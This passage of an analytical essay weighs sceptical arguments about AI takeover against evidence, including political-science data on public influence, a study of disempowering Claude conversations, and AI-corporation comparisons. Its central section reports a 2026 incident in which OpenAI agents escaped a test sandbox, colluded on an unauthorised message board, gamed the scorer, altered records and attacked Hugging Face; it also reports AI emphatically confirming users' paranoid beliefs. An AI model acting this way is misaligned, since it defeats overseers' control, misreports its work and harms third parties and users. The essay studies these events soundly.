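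The superforecasters' view does not settle the matter either. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards it because he found few of their written arguments persuasive. A participant in the 2022 tournament said that their own group hardly argued at all, and that most superforecasters in it had not engaged with the arguments in depth. Carlsmith also has doubts about his own side. He says that the people he talks to most about AI are friends and colleagues "heavily selected for being concerned", and that visions of the future as specific as this one generally turn out to be wrong.

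### El Louadi's three missing phenomena

If estimates rest on opinion, the historical record may be a better guide. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that the record counts against the worry. El Louadi, who works at a management institute in Tunis, was answering two 2025 publications, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says that both depend on an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good sketched in 1965 and Bostrom developed in 2014. According to El Louadi, that argument requires three phenomena: AI that keeps improving itself, AI with strategic awareness of its own, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He finds none of them in the record of 2023 to 2025.

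On self-improvement, he reports that every experiment designed to produce it gave modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and that people devised all the major advances in design. On strategic awareness, he argues that language models' faults, such as inventing facts and flattering the user, are ordinary statistical errors. A system that defers too much to its users bears little resemblance to the power-seeker the theory describes. On misalignment, he says that measured rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, but he cites no data.

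El Louadi also calls these dangers speculative because, unlike present harms, they do not meet the scientific standard of falsifiability. This conflicts with his claims that the evidence refutes each link in the chain and that sixty years without the predicted phenomena call for a "Bayesian update toward skepticism", meaning that people should consider the dangers less likely. Evidence can lower the probability of a claim only if different evidence would have raised it. If the absence of these phenomena from 2023 to 2025 counts against the worry, their appearance in 2026 would count in its favour. El Louadi has therefore given a good answer to the complaint that nothing could refute the worry, and a test that anyone can repeat.

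His evidence on self-improvement is weaker than it looks. His main chart shows AI progress from 2012 to 2025 as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration, but he predicted that progress from the growth in computing power instead of measuring what the systems could do. The formula he used assumes a smooth relationship between computing power and progress, so the line would have been smooth however the systems had performed.

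A second chart shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose sharply. That could mean diminishing returns, as he says, but gains also shrink on any exam as scores approach the maximum.

Grba's more basic criticism is that Bostrom calls superintelligence "obviously plausible" without explaining how it would arise. El Louadi more fairly notes that Bostrom describes several routes, including self-improving software and the emulation of human brains, but objects that nobody has shown that self-improvement works.

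### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on cybersecurity tasks, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, and OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards.

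Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 to 13 July, including the models' written reasoning. They took no payment from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, summarised the findings in a post.

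About 1,200 agents, each working in its own closed environment, used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. This began when one agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted there, and they soon had a way to cheat on the whole test. Their written reasoning shows that they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail them if the cheating was obvious. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Some tried to alter the records of what they had done, and some deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked.

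The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible, and that the message board carried more than 70,000 messages and files.

This incident matters a good deal to the complaint that nobody has seen anything of the kind. Most earlier evidence came from experiments, and a sceptic could say that researchers had staged the situations. OpenAI set up this test too, but the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of a company that had no part in it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which agents escaped closed environments to cheat on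 tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

But the agents did not gain lasting power over anyone. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others were looking for answers to particular tasks or for access to shared computing resources. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a typical example of the most serious cases he and his colleagues found, an agent submitted a harmful software change with a misleading description. By late August OpenAI had paused some of its work, handed transcripts to outsiders and published its own account, which it could not have done if people had lost control.

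The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July. The account of why the agents acted as they did relies on their written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that drove their behaviour.

### El Louadi's test in 2026

El Louadi does not define strategic awareness, but Carlsmith applies the term to systems whose plans draw on a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining and keeping power over people and the world would do for them. The agents in July met part of this description. Without being told to, they divided up the work over several days, gave up individual results for the benefit of the group, and sought access to other systems because it would help them with their task. This was a small but real instance of instrumental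 convergence. But the agents' plans aimed only at a test score, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they treated power over humans as useful. In late 2025, "none observed" was a fair summary of AI systems' strategic planning against their operators, at least outside experiments. That summary is now out of date, although nobody has yet observed full-blown planning of this kind.

OpenAI says that the models' actions in the July attack were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The attack killed nobody. A single incident cannot show whether such misalignment is intractable, because a problem proves intractable only when many serious attempts to fix it have failed. El Louadi's point about falling failure rates would be reassuring if it held up, but the number of failures also depends on how many tasks companies run. If each task becomes ten times less likely to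 go badly wrong while companies run a hundred times as many tasks, the number of failures still rises tenfold.

It is also odd to wait for a clear case of lethal misalignment that nobody can fix, because by then it would be too late to act. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this about existential risks in general. A more useful test is whether milder versions of the same failure have occurred, and the July attack was one.

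The attack provides almost no evidence about self-improvement, because the agents were trying to beat a test, not to build better models. METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can handle has doubled faster since 2024 is more relevant. El Louadi's chart could not have shown that kind of acceleration, but its cause is still unclear. Progress would speed up if AI systems helped to write the next generation's software, but a large increase in spending would have the same effect. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement on automated AI development is evidence of what well-placed people expect or see beginning, but it isn't a measurement.

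Carlsmith's version of the argument, like Bales's, does not depend on runaway self-improvement. He says he puts less weight on it, and on very rapid progress, than some writers do, and neither appears in his six steps. To use the record against his version, a sceptic would need to look at deployment, power-seeking and people's ability to correct it.

### Whether careless companies are to blame

A sceptic can accept everything in the August reports and still say that they describe negligence rather than machines rebelling. There is plenty to support this reading. OpenAI set its models cybersecurity tasks, reduced their safeguards, and relied on an environment that it wrongly believed was isolated. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. On this reading, OpenAI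 is to blame in the same way as a chemical plant's owner who causes a leak by skimping on valves, and there is no need to speculate about what the agents were trying to do. The reading also fits El Louadi's broader view, taken partly from Meredith Whittaker, that the real danger is a few very powerful companies that answer to nobody.

The comparison with a chemical leak fails in one respect, because a leak does not try to conceal itself. Carlsmith makes this point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up. The July agents did try, clumsily, to hide evidence of their cheating. A sceptic may answer that "trying" is a misleading word for software whose training rewarded high scores. The word may be misleading, but when training that rewards a score produces behaviour nobody intended, that is still what people mean by misalignment.

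Carelessness is also part of the case for worry. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to use powerful systems despite the danger, and others to follow for fear of falling behind. Garrison Lovely's argument from the left rests on the same expectation. So a finding that OpenAI was careless would show that the worry is misplaced only if the remedy were easy and ordinary diligence were enough to prevent such attacks.

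No outsider has established whether it would have been. OpenAI and the METR investigators agreed that the independent report would not cover the quality of the safeguards, the extent of the breach or OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI chose the advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, that it brought in to check its own key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst of them, ideally through independent researchers, who would ask what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

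Such investigations could distinguish between the two readings. If negligence was the main cause, incidents should become rare at companies that keep full safeguards in place and watch their agents closely. If current training methods tend to produce agents that cheat and seek access they were not given, incidents should continue even at those companies. METR found dozens of cases across all the major companies, which makes it hard to blame OpenAI alone, though all of those companies may have been careless.

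The answer also affects what governments can do. El Louadi objects that nobody can design rules for a dangerous AI system before one exists. Since July, regulators have had a concrete failure to work from, documented with transcripts and dates, which the company noticed too late. Assuming his first three claims were true, Carlsmith gave a 35 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would never cause a trillion dollars of damage, partly because he expected a good number of smaller failures to come first and thought people might respond to them adequately.

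## Measurements of how much power ordinary people have now

Some sceptics say that ordinary people have little power to lose. Political scientists have tried to measure that power for seventy years. Their results suggest that the public's influence over government policy is small but not zero, though the findings depend heavily on what researchers count as power.

### What counts as power

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that the leaders of the country's corporations, armed forces and federal government made the important decisions, while Congress and the voters dealt with lesser questions. He wrote that these leaders had similar backgrounds and moved between the same posts.

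The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that holding a high position does not prove that someone gets his way. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded whose proposals succeeded. Different people prevailed in each field, so he concluded that many groups competed and no single elite ran the city.

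Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that Dahl's method missed every issue that never came up for a decision. Matthew Crenson later gave the example of Gary, Indiana, a steel town that U.S. Steel had founded. Gary adopted rules on air pollution more than a decade after neighbouring East Chicago, although the company took little open part in the debate. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes went further and argued that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they never complain.

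Each view requires a different measurement. A follower of Mills would trace who holds the top posts and how they are connected, while a follower of Dahl would count wins and losses in open disputes. Bachrach and Baratz would look for grievances that never reach a vote. Lukes would need to know what people would want if nobody powerful had influenced them, which is very hard to observe. The most famous modern study uses a method close to Dahl's but reaches a conclusion that sounds like Mills.

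### Gilens and Page's 1,779 questions

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income. They scored the positions of major interest groups and checked whether the change happened within four years.

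The coefficients below show how strongly adoption went with each group's support. In the right-hand column, the other two groups' positions are held constant.

| Whose position | On its own | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's analysis, average citizens' opinions seem to matter a good deal when considered alone, but hardly at all once the affluent and interest groups are included. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and that they get the policies they favour only because richer people favour them too. Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, a conclusion Gilens and Page had not drawn.

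If these findings are right, they strongly support the sceptics. But even with the affluent and interest groups included, the model accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in what became policy.

### Recounting the same data

The main statistical difficulty is that the two income groups want nearly the same things, so it is hard to tell which group policymakers respond to. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between their levels of support is 0.94, where 1 would mean the two moved in perfect step. Gilens and Page lowered this to 0.78 by correcting for survey errors that affect both groups.

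Bashir (2015) tested how much this matters by generating artificial data with the same correlations. He set the average citizen's true coefficient at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, and ran the same kind of calculation many times. In more than a fifth of the trials, average citizens wrongly appeared to have essentially no influence. The error went away when he made the two groups' opinions less alike.

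In Bashir's own simulations, a true coefficient of 0.41 was about 40 per cent as likely as one of 0.03 to produce the published result. The low figure is therefore still the better guess, but the method cannot rule out a much higher one.

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien compared the majority view in each group and found that the middle and the rich agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or 89.6 per cent. On the other 185, the rich got the outcome they wanted 98 times (53 per cent) and the middle 87 times (47 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. In the 101 disputes where support differed by at least ten percentage points between the two groups, the rich got their way 56 times and the middle 45 times.

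The rich did have an advantage in getting policy changed. Proposals that the rich favoured and the middle opposed passed 37 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for proposals that the middle favoured and the rich did not. Some of the changes the rich got were liberal, such as access to the abortion pill RU-486, which most middle-income people opposed. Of the changes that passed against the wishes of the middle, 15 were conservative, eight were liberal and the rest were neither.

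The poor, at the 10th percentile of income, did worse. Proposals that only they favoured passed 18.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than proposals that all three groups opposed, though that difference could be chance. Proposals that the poor and the middle favoured but the rich did not passed 20.4 per cent of the time.

### How a coefficient near zero fits with winning often

If a government did exactly what the rich wanted and ignored everyone else, people on middle incomes would still get their way whenever they agreed with the rich. If they agreed on 90 questions out of 100, their success rate would be 90 per cent, even though their coefficient, which measures their influence on policy, would be zero.

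The real figures need a second explanation, because the middle class won almost half of its actual disputes with the rich. Gilens and Page measured how strongly each group supported a proposal, while Branham and colleagues measured only which side the majority of each group took. Strength of support matters most where the groups agree. Among proposals that both groups favoured, 44 per cent passed when the rich were keener and 35 per cent when the middle class was. Among proposals that both opposed, 17 per cent passed when the rich were more opposed and 28 per cent when the middle class was.

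The famous coefficients therefore come largely from questions on which both majorities agreed. When Branham and colleagues ran the regression on only the 185 questions on which they disagreed, they could not tell whether either group's opinion made a difference. This is partly because the sample is small, so the result is weak evidence of equal influence, but it does undercut the claim that average citizens generally lose when they disagree with the affluent.

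Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that the remaining inequality changes few outcomes. The policies that the middle like best are usually also those that the rich like best, so policy ends up roughly where it would be if politicians followed the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that such agreement is not enough, and that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this difference came from about 5 per cent of the data. Giving the middle the same success rate on those proposals would have changed about 20 outcomes, or 1.1 per cent of all the proposals.

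Gilens's objection to relying on coincidence is a serious one in the debate about AI takeover. People who get what they want because their rulers happen to want it too are well off for now, but they have no protection if their rulers change their minds. They still have good policies to lose, though, so a new ruler who wanted different things could leave them much worse off even if they never had any control.

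Lukes would ask why the groups agree. Even the opinions of the rich and the poor have a correlation of 0.84, which Branham and colleagues find puzzling because the two groups' interests seem so different. Perhaps most proposals have little to do with income. The wealthy may also influence what everyone else wants through the media they own and the campaigns they pay for. A survey that records people's opinions but not how they formed them cannot distinguish between these explanations.

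The data also can't show the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz described. Pollsters ask about proposals already in the news, so a change that powerful people have kept out of politics never becomes one of the 1,779 questions. But the public can keep things off the agenda too. A politician who knows voters would punish a plan to abolish state pensions will probably never propose it, and that success for voters doesn't appear in the data either.

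### Simpson's paradox

In May 2026 Enns published a more technical criticism of a method that Gilens had used in earlier work and that many researchers copied. To separate the influence of rich and poor, Gilens looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten points. On those proposals, the coefficient was 0.02 for support among the poor and 0.46 for support among the rich.

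Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this selection creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears in the combined data. The proposals fall into two groups, those that the rich like more than the poor do and those that the rich like less. Proposals in the first group pass more often at any given level of support.

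Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the batch the rich prefer, proposals with 30 per cent support among the poor pass 40 per cent of the time, and those with 50 per cent support pass 50 per cent of the time. In the other batch, proposals with 50 per cent support among the poor pass 25 per cent of the time, and those with 70 per cent support pass 35 per cent of the time. Within each batch, 20 more points of support from the poor raise the chance of passing by ten points. But if the batches are combined, and each has the same number of proposals at 50 per cent support, the pass rates at 30, 50 and 70 per cent support are 40, 37.5 and 35 per cent. The poor then seem to have no influence, or even to make the proposals they support less likely to pass.

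Enns then simulated a country in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence and applied Gilens's method to it. The typical coefficients were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, almost the same as Gilens's real figures. When he added a term marking each proposal's batch to the analysis of the real data, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the rich.

The same method gives strange results elsewhere. In 2023 Kopkin and Roberts used it to compare men with women, and found that women's preferences had essentially no relationship with what became policy. Women are more than half of the American electorate and vote more than men, so it would be surprising if politicians ignored them completely.

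This is good evidence that the method can produce an estimate of zero influence where there is some. It is much weaker evidence that rich and poor have equal influence, because proposals that the rich prefer do pass more often, and that could be a result of their power. Enns calls the evidence on this point inconclusive, and he thinks Gilens's data cannot settle whether influence is unequal. He warns that failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. He does find that policy reflects the preferences of the public as a whole, even after allowing for the positions of business and other interest groups.

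### The very rich, and Europe

Both sides of this dispute also study people who are much less rich than billionaires, so their findings are a poor test of whether billionaires rule. A family at the 90th income percentile made just over $155,000 in 2022. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that much together. Some political networks of the superrich ask for more than that in donations every year.

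Gilens and Page suspect that much of the influence they detected belongs to multimillionaires and billionaires, whom their surveys cannot isolate. At a debate reported by the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, Page said that the truly wealthy want quite different things from government than average people do. If so, the 90 per cent agreement between middle-income people and the merely affluent is weak evidence of how often the public agrees with billionaires. A few hundred people may have far more influence than any coefficient shows.

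Evidence from other countries is just as divided. Wouter Schakel in the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen in Norway used Gilens's approach and found that policy responded much more to the affluent. Private money plays a smaller part in politics in both countries than in the United States, so if these findings hold, campaign donations can't fully explain the difference. Enns says his criticism affects both studies. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell reached a milder conclusion in their comparative study, *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*.

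Other research compares legislators' votes with their constituents' opinions. As Enns recounts, Larry Bartels found that American senators responded unequally to rich and poor but could not rule out equal treatment in the House of Representatives. Bhatti and Erikson repeated the Senate analysis with much larger samples and found no evidence of a difference. In California, Brunner, Ross and Washington compared legislators' votes on 77 issues with how the richest and poorest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals, and did not find that lower-income people were less well represented. In some other studies, which income group does better depends on the party in power or the kind of policy, and occasionally the middle or bottom group does best.

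### Whether people feel they have a say

In 2023, the *OECD Survey on Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* found that about three in ten people across 30 countries thought their political system let people like them have a say in what the government does.

There is less evidence about control over AI. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues report that in a 2024 Pew survey, 55 per cent of American adults and 57 per cent of AI experts said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. This suggests that knowing a lot about AI does not make people feel in control of it.

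These answers measure feelings, which can be wrong in either direction. Someone may feel powerless because her own vote has never decided an election, even though millions of votes like hers have. Someone else may feel in control of a choice that an advertiser steered. But the wish for more control suggests that people haven't given up on having any. Enns adds that wrongly telling people that politicians ignore them may discourage them from taking part in politics, which would make the claim truer.

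### Conversations with Claude

People with no influence over the government still make decisions about their own lives, and a sceptic could say that AI doesn't interfere with those decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of whether that is true. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, from one week in December 2025.

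They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature against her own values. Or she might ask it to write her public comment and send one that misstates her view.

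This definition leaves out wealth and freedom, so a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. Losing a skill counts as a loss of power only if the person needs it to see clearly or act as she wishes. A driver who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses GPS has therefore lost no power. The measure is closer to Lukes's idea than anything in the policy studies, although it does not require that anybody gain from the distortion.

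The researchers could rarely see what users really valued or what they did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

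Severe cases were rare:

| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Each between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with her values | 0.018% |

In the most common severe pattern, users asked Claude to confirm a belief, such as that the security services were following them, and it did so emphatically. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once. The risk was highest when people asked about their private lives. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, the topic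 of around 40 per cent of all conversations.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a system with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, even though these are a small share of the total. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers cannot say why. New models appeared at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in the system, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

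Users rated conversations with disempowering potential higher than average. Ratings fell well below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or made value judgements that were not really theirs. Users who had adopted a distorted belief were still unusually satisfied, presumably because they did not know it was distorted. This is a problem for companies that train their systems on user approval, and for anyone who hopes that users will notice and object to a loss of agency.

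The study has large gaps. It covers one company's product, most of its evidence comes from ratings by that company's own models, and it examines each conversation separately, so it misses effects that build up over months. It also does not count the people whom AI helped to understand a contract or challenge a bill, so it cannot show whether AI reduces people's agency on balance. But its findings make it hard to maintain that AI leaves agency unchanged. The users who regretted sending a message had some agency to lose, however little influence they had over Congress.

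### How little "little" is

Branham and colleagues published counts that allow a rough estimate of the public's share of political power. Of the 1,779 proposals, 588 passed. If the government had picked 588 at random, some outcomes would still have matched what each group's majority wanted. The table compares that chance rate with the actual rate.

| Income group | Outcomes that matched its majority (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
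|---|---|---|
| Rich (90th percentile) | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| Middle (50th percentile) | 53.1 | 46.8 |
| Poor (10th percentile) | 52.4 | 47.5 |

On this crude measure, the poor did about five points better than chance, middle-income people about six and the rich about seven. By this standard, neither ordinary people nor the affluent have much power. Much of the rest of what determines policy is inertia, because American institutions make it far easier to block a change than to pass one.

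Public support still made a visible difference. Proposals passed 24 per cent of the time when all three groups opposed them and 40 per cent of the time when all three favoured them. If the 881 proposals that all three favoured had passed at the lower rate, about 142 fewer would have become policy over the 22 years, or six or seven a year. That estimate is too high if politicians often persuaded the public of things they had already decided to do, and too low if fear of the voters kept many unpopular ideas from being proposed.

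Those six or seven policies a year reflect the influence of the public as a whole. One voter among more than a hundred million has practically no influence on any of them, which is probably what many people mean when they say they have no power. But the argument that they would lose nothing in a takeover depends on the stronger claim that they have no power even collectively, and the data do not support that. How long they would keep their collective power if nobody needed their work is a separate question.

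The policy studies also leave out the ability to correct what happens, which is the form of power that matters most to the definition of takeover. Gilens and Page recorded whether proposals became policy, not whether voters could dismiss the people responsible. American voters voted the governing party out of the White House in 2016, 2020 and 2024.

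## Comparing AI with corporations, markets and states

A sceptic can accept that the public has some political power, since American voters can dismiss a president, and still say that large, impersonal systems govern most of people's lives. A warehouse worker's pay depends on a labour market that no one directs or can vote out, her mortgage rate on how thousands of investors react to one another, and her sick pay on which box an official ticks. None of these systems exists for her sake, and nobody fully understands them. Yet people have lived with such systems for two centuries and have mostly grown richer and lived longer. On this view AI is at most one more of them, and people who fear losing control to something inhuman are worried about something that happened long ago.

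### Markets, bureaucracies and language models as summaries

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have developed this argument in detail. They started from a joke among people who follow AI, a drawing of a language model as a shoggoth with a smiley face. Shoggoths are shapeless slaves that revolt against their masters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of an essay the two wrote for *The Economist*, replies that markets, bureaucracies and democracies are shoggoths too, and far bigger ones. Shalizi had made a similar point on his blog, Three-Toed Sloth (2010), about the "Singularity", a predicted moment when technology changes human life beyond recognition. He wrote that it had already happened, as the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918.

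On their account, each of these systems compresses more knowledge than any person could hold. A car maker can use prices to decide what to buy without knowing how miners extract lithium or how engineers build batteries. A tax office sorts citizens into categories because it cannot know each one individually. An opinion poll reduces millions of half-formed views to a percentage, and a language model does something similar with a vast body of text.

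In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call such summaries "coarse-grainings", simplified representations that keep some features of a complicated reality and discard the rest. The choice of what to discard creates winners and losers. Merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt robbed, but the system looked so technical that they struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar quarrels over AI. A language model trades worse performance in rare situations for good performance on average, so people in those situations are likely to lose out, and they may find it even harder than the farmers did to explain why.

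They also doubt that AI will give rulers perfect control. Someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the American government, told one of them that firing expert staff would not matter because AGI would arrive in 2026. They reply that officials do much more than carry out orders, because they must weigh aims that have no common measure, such as reviving an economy and helping the unemployed today, and no program can calculate the right balance. Subordinates also adapt. Chinese officials already manipulate the statistics by which their superiors judge them, and they could learn to manipulate the documents given to a superior's language model.

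This argument is persuasive about how institutions will absorb AI, but it is a weaker reason not to worry about a takeover. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. However, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved more like a badly supervised team of people than like a price or a library catalogue.

The older systems have also done great harm. Farrell and Shalizi mention that provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, that the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and that more than 30 million people starved. Humans ran that entire system, and it didn't take a rebellion to cause these deaths. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies equipped with language models will be less amenable to control than critics fear and enthusiasts hope. That should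 reassure people who worry about an all-seeing dictator, but not people who worry about AI takeover, because a system that nobody can steer is close to what they fear.

### Runciman's artificial agents

Farrell and Shalizi deny that markets and bureaucracies have intentions. In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023), a professor of politics at Cambridge, comes closer to granting them to states and corporations. He starts from a seventeenth-century picture of the state as an automaton, a giant artificial man, and argues that states and companies act in ways that we cannot reduce to the thoughts and actions of their members. They keep working when the people change, and other people can copy their design. He notes that Denmark and South Korea have both prospered under the modern design, though they have little else in common. He calls the transformation that followed, in which life expectancy more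 than doubled, "the First Singularity".

This history does not reassure Runciman, though it could reassure a sceptic, since humanity has already handed enormous power to inhuman agents and come out ahead. Those agents have also produced global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage, and he thinks they could still end the world. He stresses that states and corporations made AI possible and will compete to control it. The phrase "one more system" is therefore misleading, because AI is arriving inside the systems that already hold power. He asks what would happen if states, companies and thinking machines began to cooperate without considering humans. According to TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series Hosts David Runciman* (2024), his practical advice is to extend to AI the checks that societies have applied to governments and corporations.

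### Chiang's charge of projection

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang uses the resemblance between AI and corporations to criticise the people who fear AI. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discusses Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that wrecks civilisation to grow more strawberries. He thinks it describes the technology industry, which also pursues growth without regard for the consequences, and concludes that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He later said more generally that most fears about AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism" (quoted on kottke.org in *Imagining an Alternative to AI-Supercharged Capitalism*).

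Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied to Chiang on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts that corporations resemble the feared AI. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this, and a superintelligence might likewise understand human values and ignore them. But he thinks Chiang wrongly infers from the resemblance that such an AI will never be built. A fusion power plant would resemble a star because the same process drives both, and that is no reason to think engineers will never build one. Alexander also thinks it is too easy to explain the fear as projection. One could equally say that Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because he was a superstar who drew resources away from the humanities. Alexander adds that the theory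 came from Nick Bostrom in Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley took it up.

Several readers commented beneath the post that Chiang was attacking capitalism and using AI only as a way to examine it, which would mean his essay is not an argument against AI being dangerous. They are probably right about his main purpose, but he does make one direct argument about AI. He says the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as well picture a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems. A commenter replied that a powerful enough mathematician would turn other people's atoms into extra brain. That reply works only if the machine aims to prove as many theorems as possible.

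Some people who accept the comparison between AI and corporations conclude that corporations, or the people who own them, are the real danger. Others conclude that humanity can live with powerful agents whose goals differ from its own, because it already lives with corporations.

### Whether AI's owners are the real threat

In Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*, Joseph Jones, who teaches media ethics at West Virginia University, argues that we should ask who owns AI instead of fearing that it will take over. Insurers, for example, monitor patients' sleep apnoea machines and deny coverage for improper use. Facebook used AI to keep people on its platform, which led to more bullying, hate speech and disinformation. In both cases the technology did roughly what its owners were paid to make it do.

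Swoboda and colleagues examine a broader argument of this kind, which they call the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean ignorance and bias as well as selfishness and recklessness, whether in the people who design AI, those who use it or those who regulate it. The argument has four steps:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human frailty.
2. Society can therefore reduce the threat by reducing the relevant frailties.
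3. Society has good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of AI takeover.

The opening claim, that harm from technology comes from human frailty, is doubtful. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and take reasonable care, but whose results become dangerous when someone combines them. A defender can reply that failing to foresee the combination is also a frailty. But if every harm from technology counts as human frailty once we trace the decisions back far enough, the claim is trivially true and doesn't help us decide what to fix.

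The final step doesn't follow easily either. Finding out which frailties matter most may require studying how a takeover could happen, and a defender would still have to explain why society can't work on both the frailties and takeover. Some frailties may also be impossible to fix. Swoboda and colleagues observe that experts as eminent as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree wildly about the danger, so at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. They accept that much of the risk from AI would shrink if people behaved better, but deny that this makes research on takeover unnecessary.

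The attack on Hugging Face shows that blaming an AI's owners overlooks the problem of controlling the AI. OpenAI was responsible for its agents, but it had not ordered the attack. A less greedy owner might have been more careful, but would still have needed some way to control the agents.

### Grace's argument that the case proves too much

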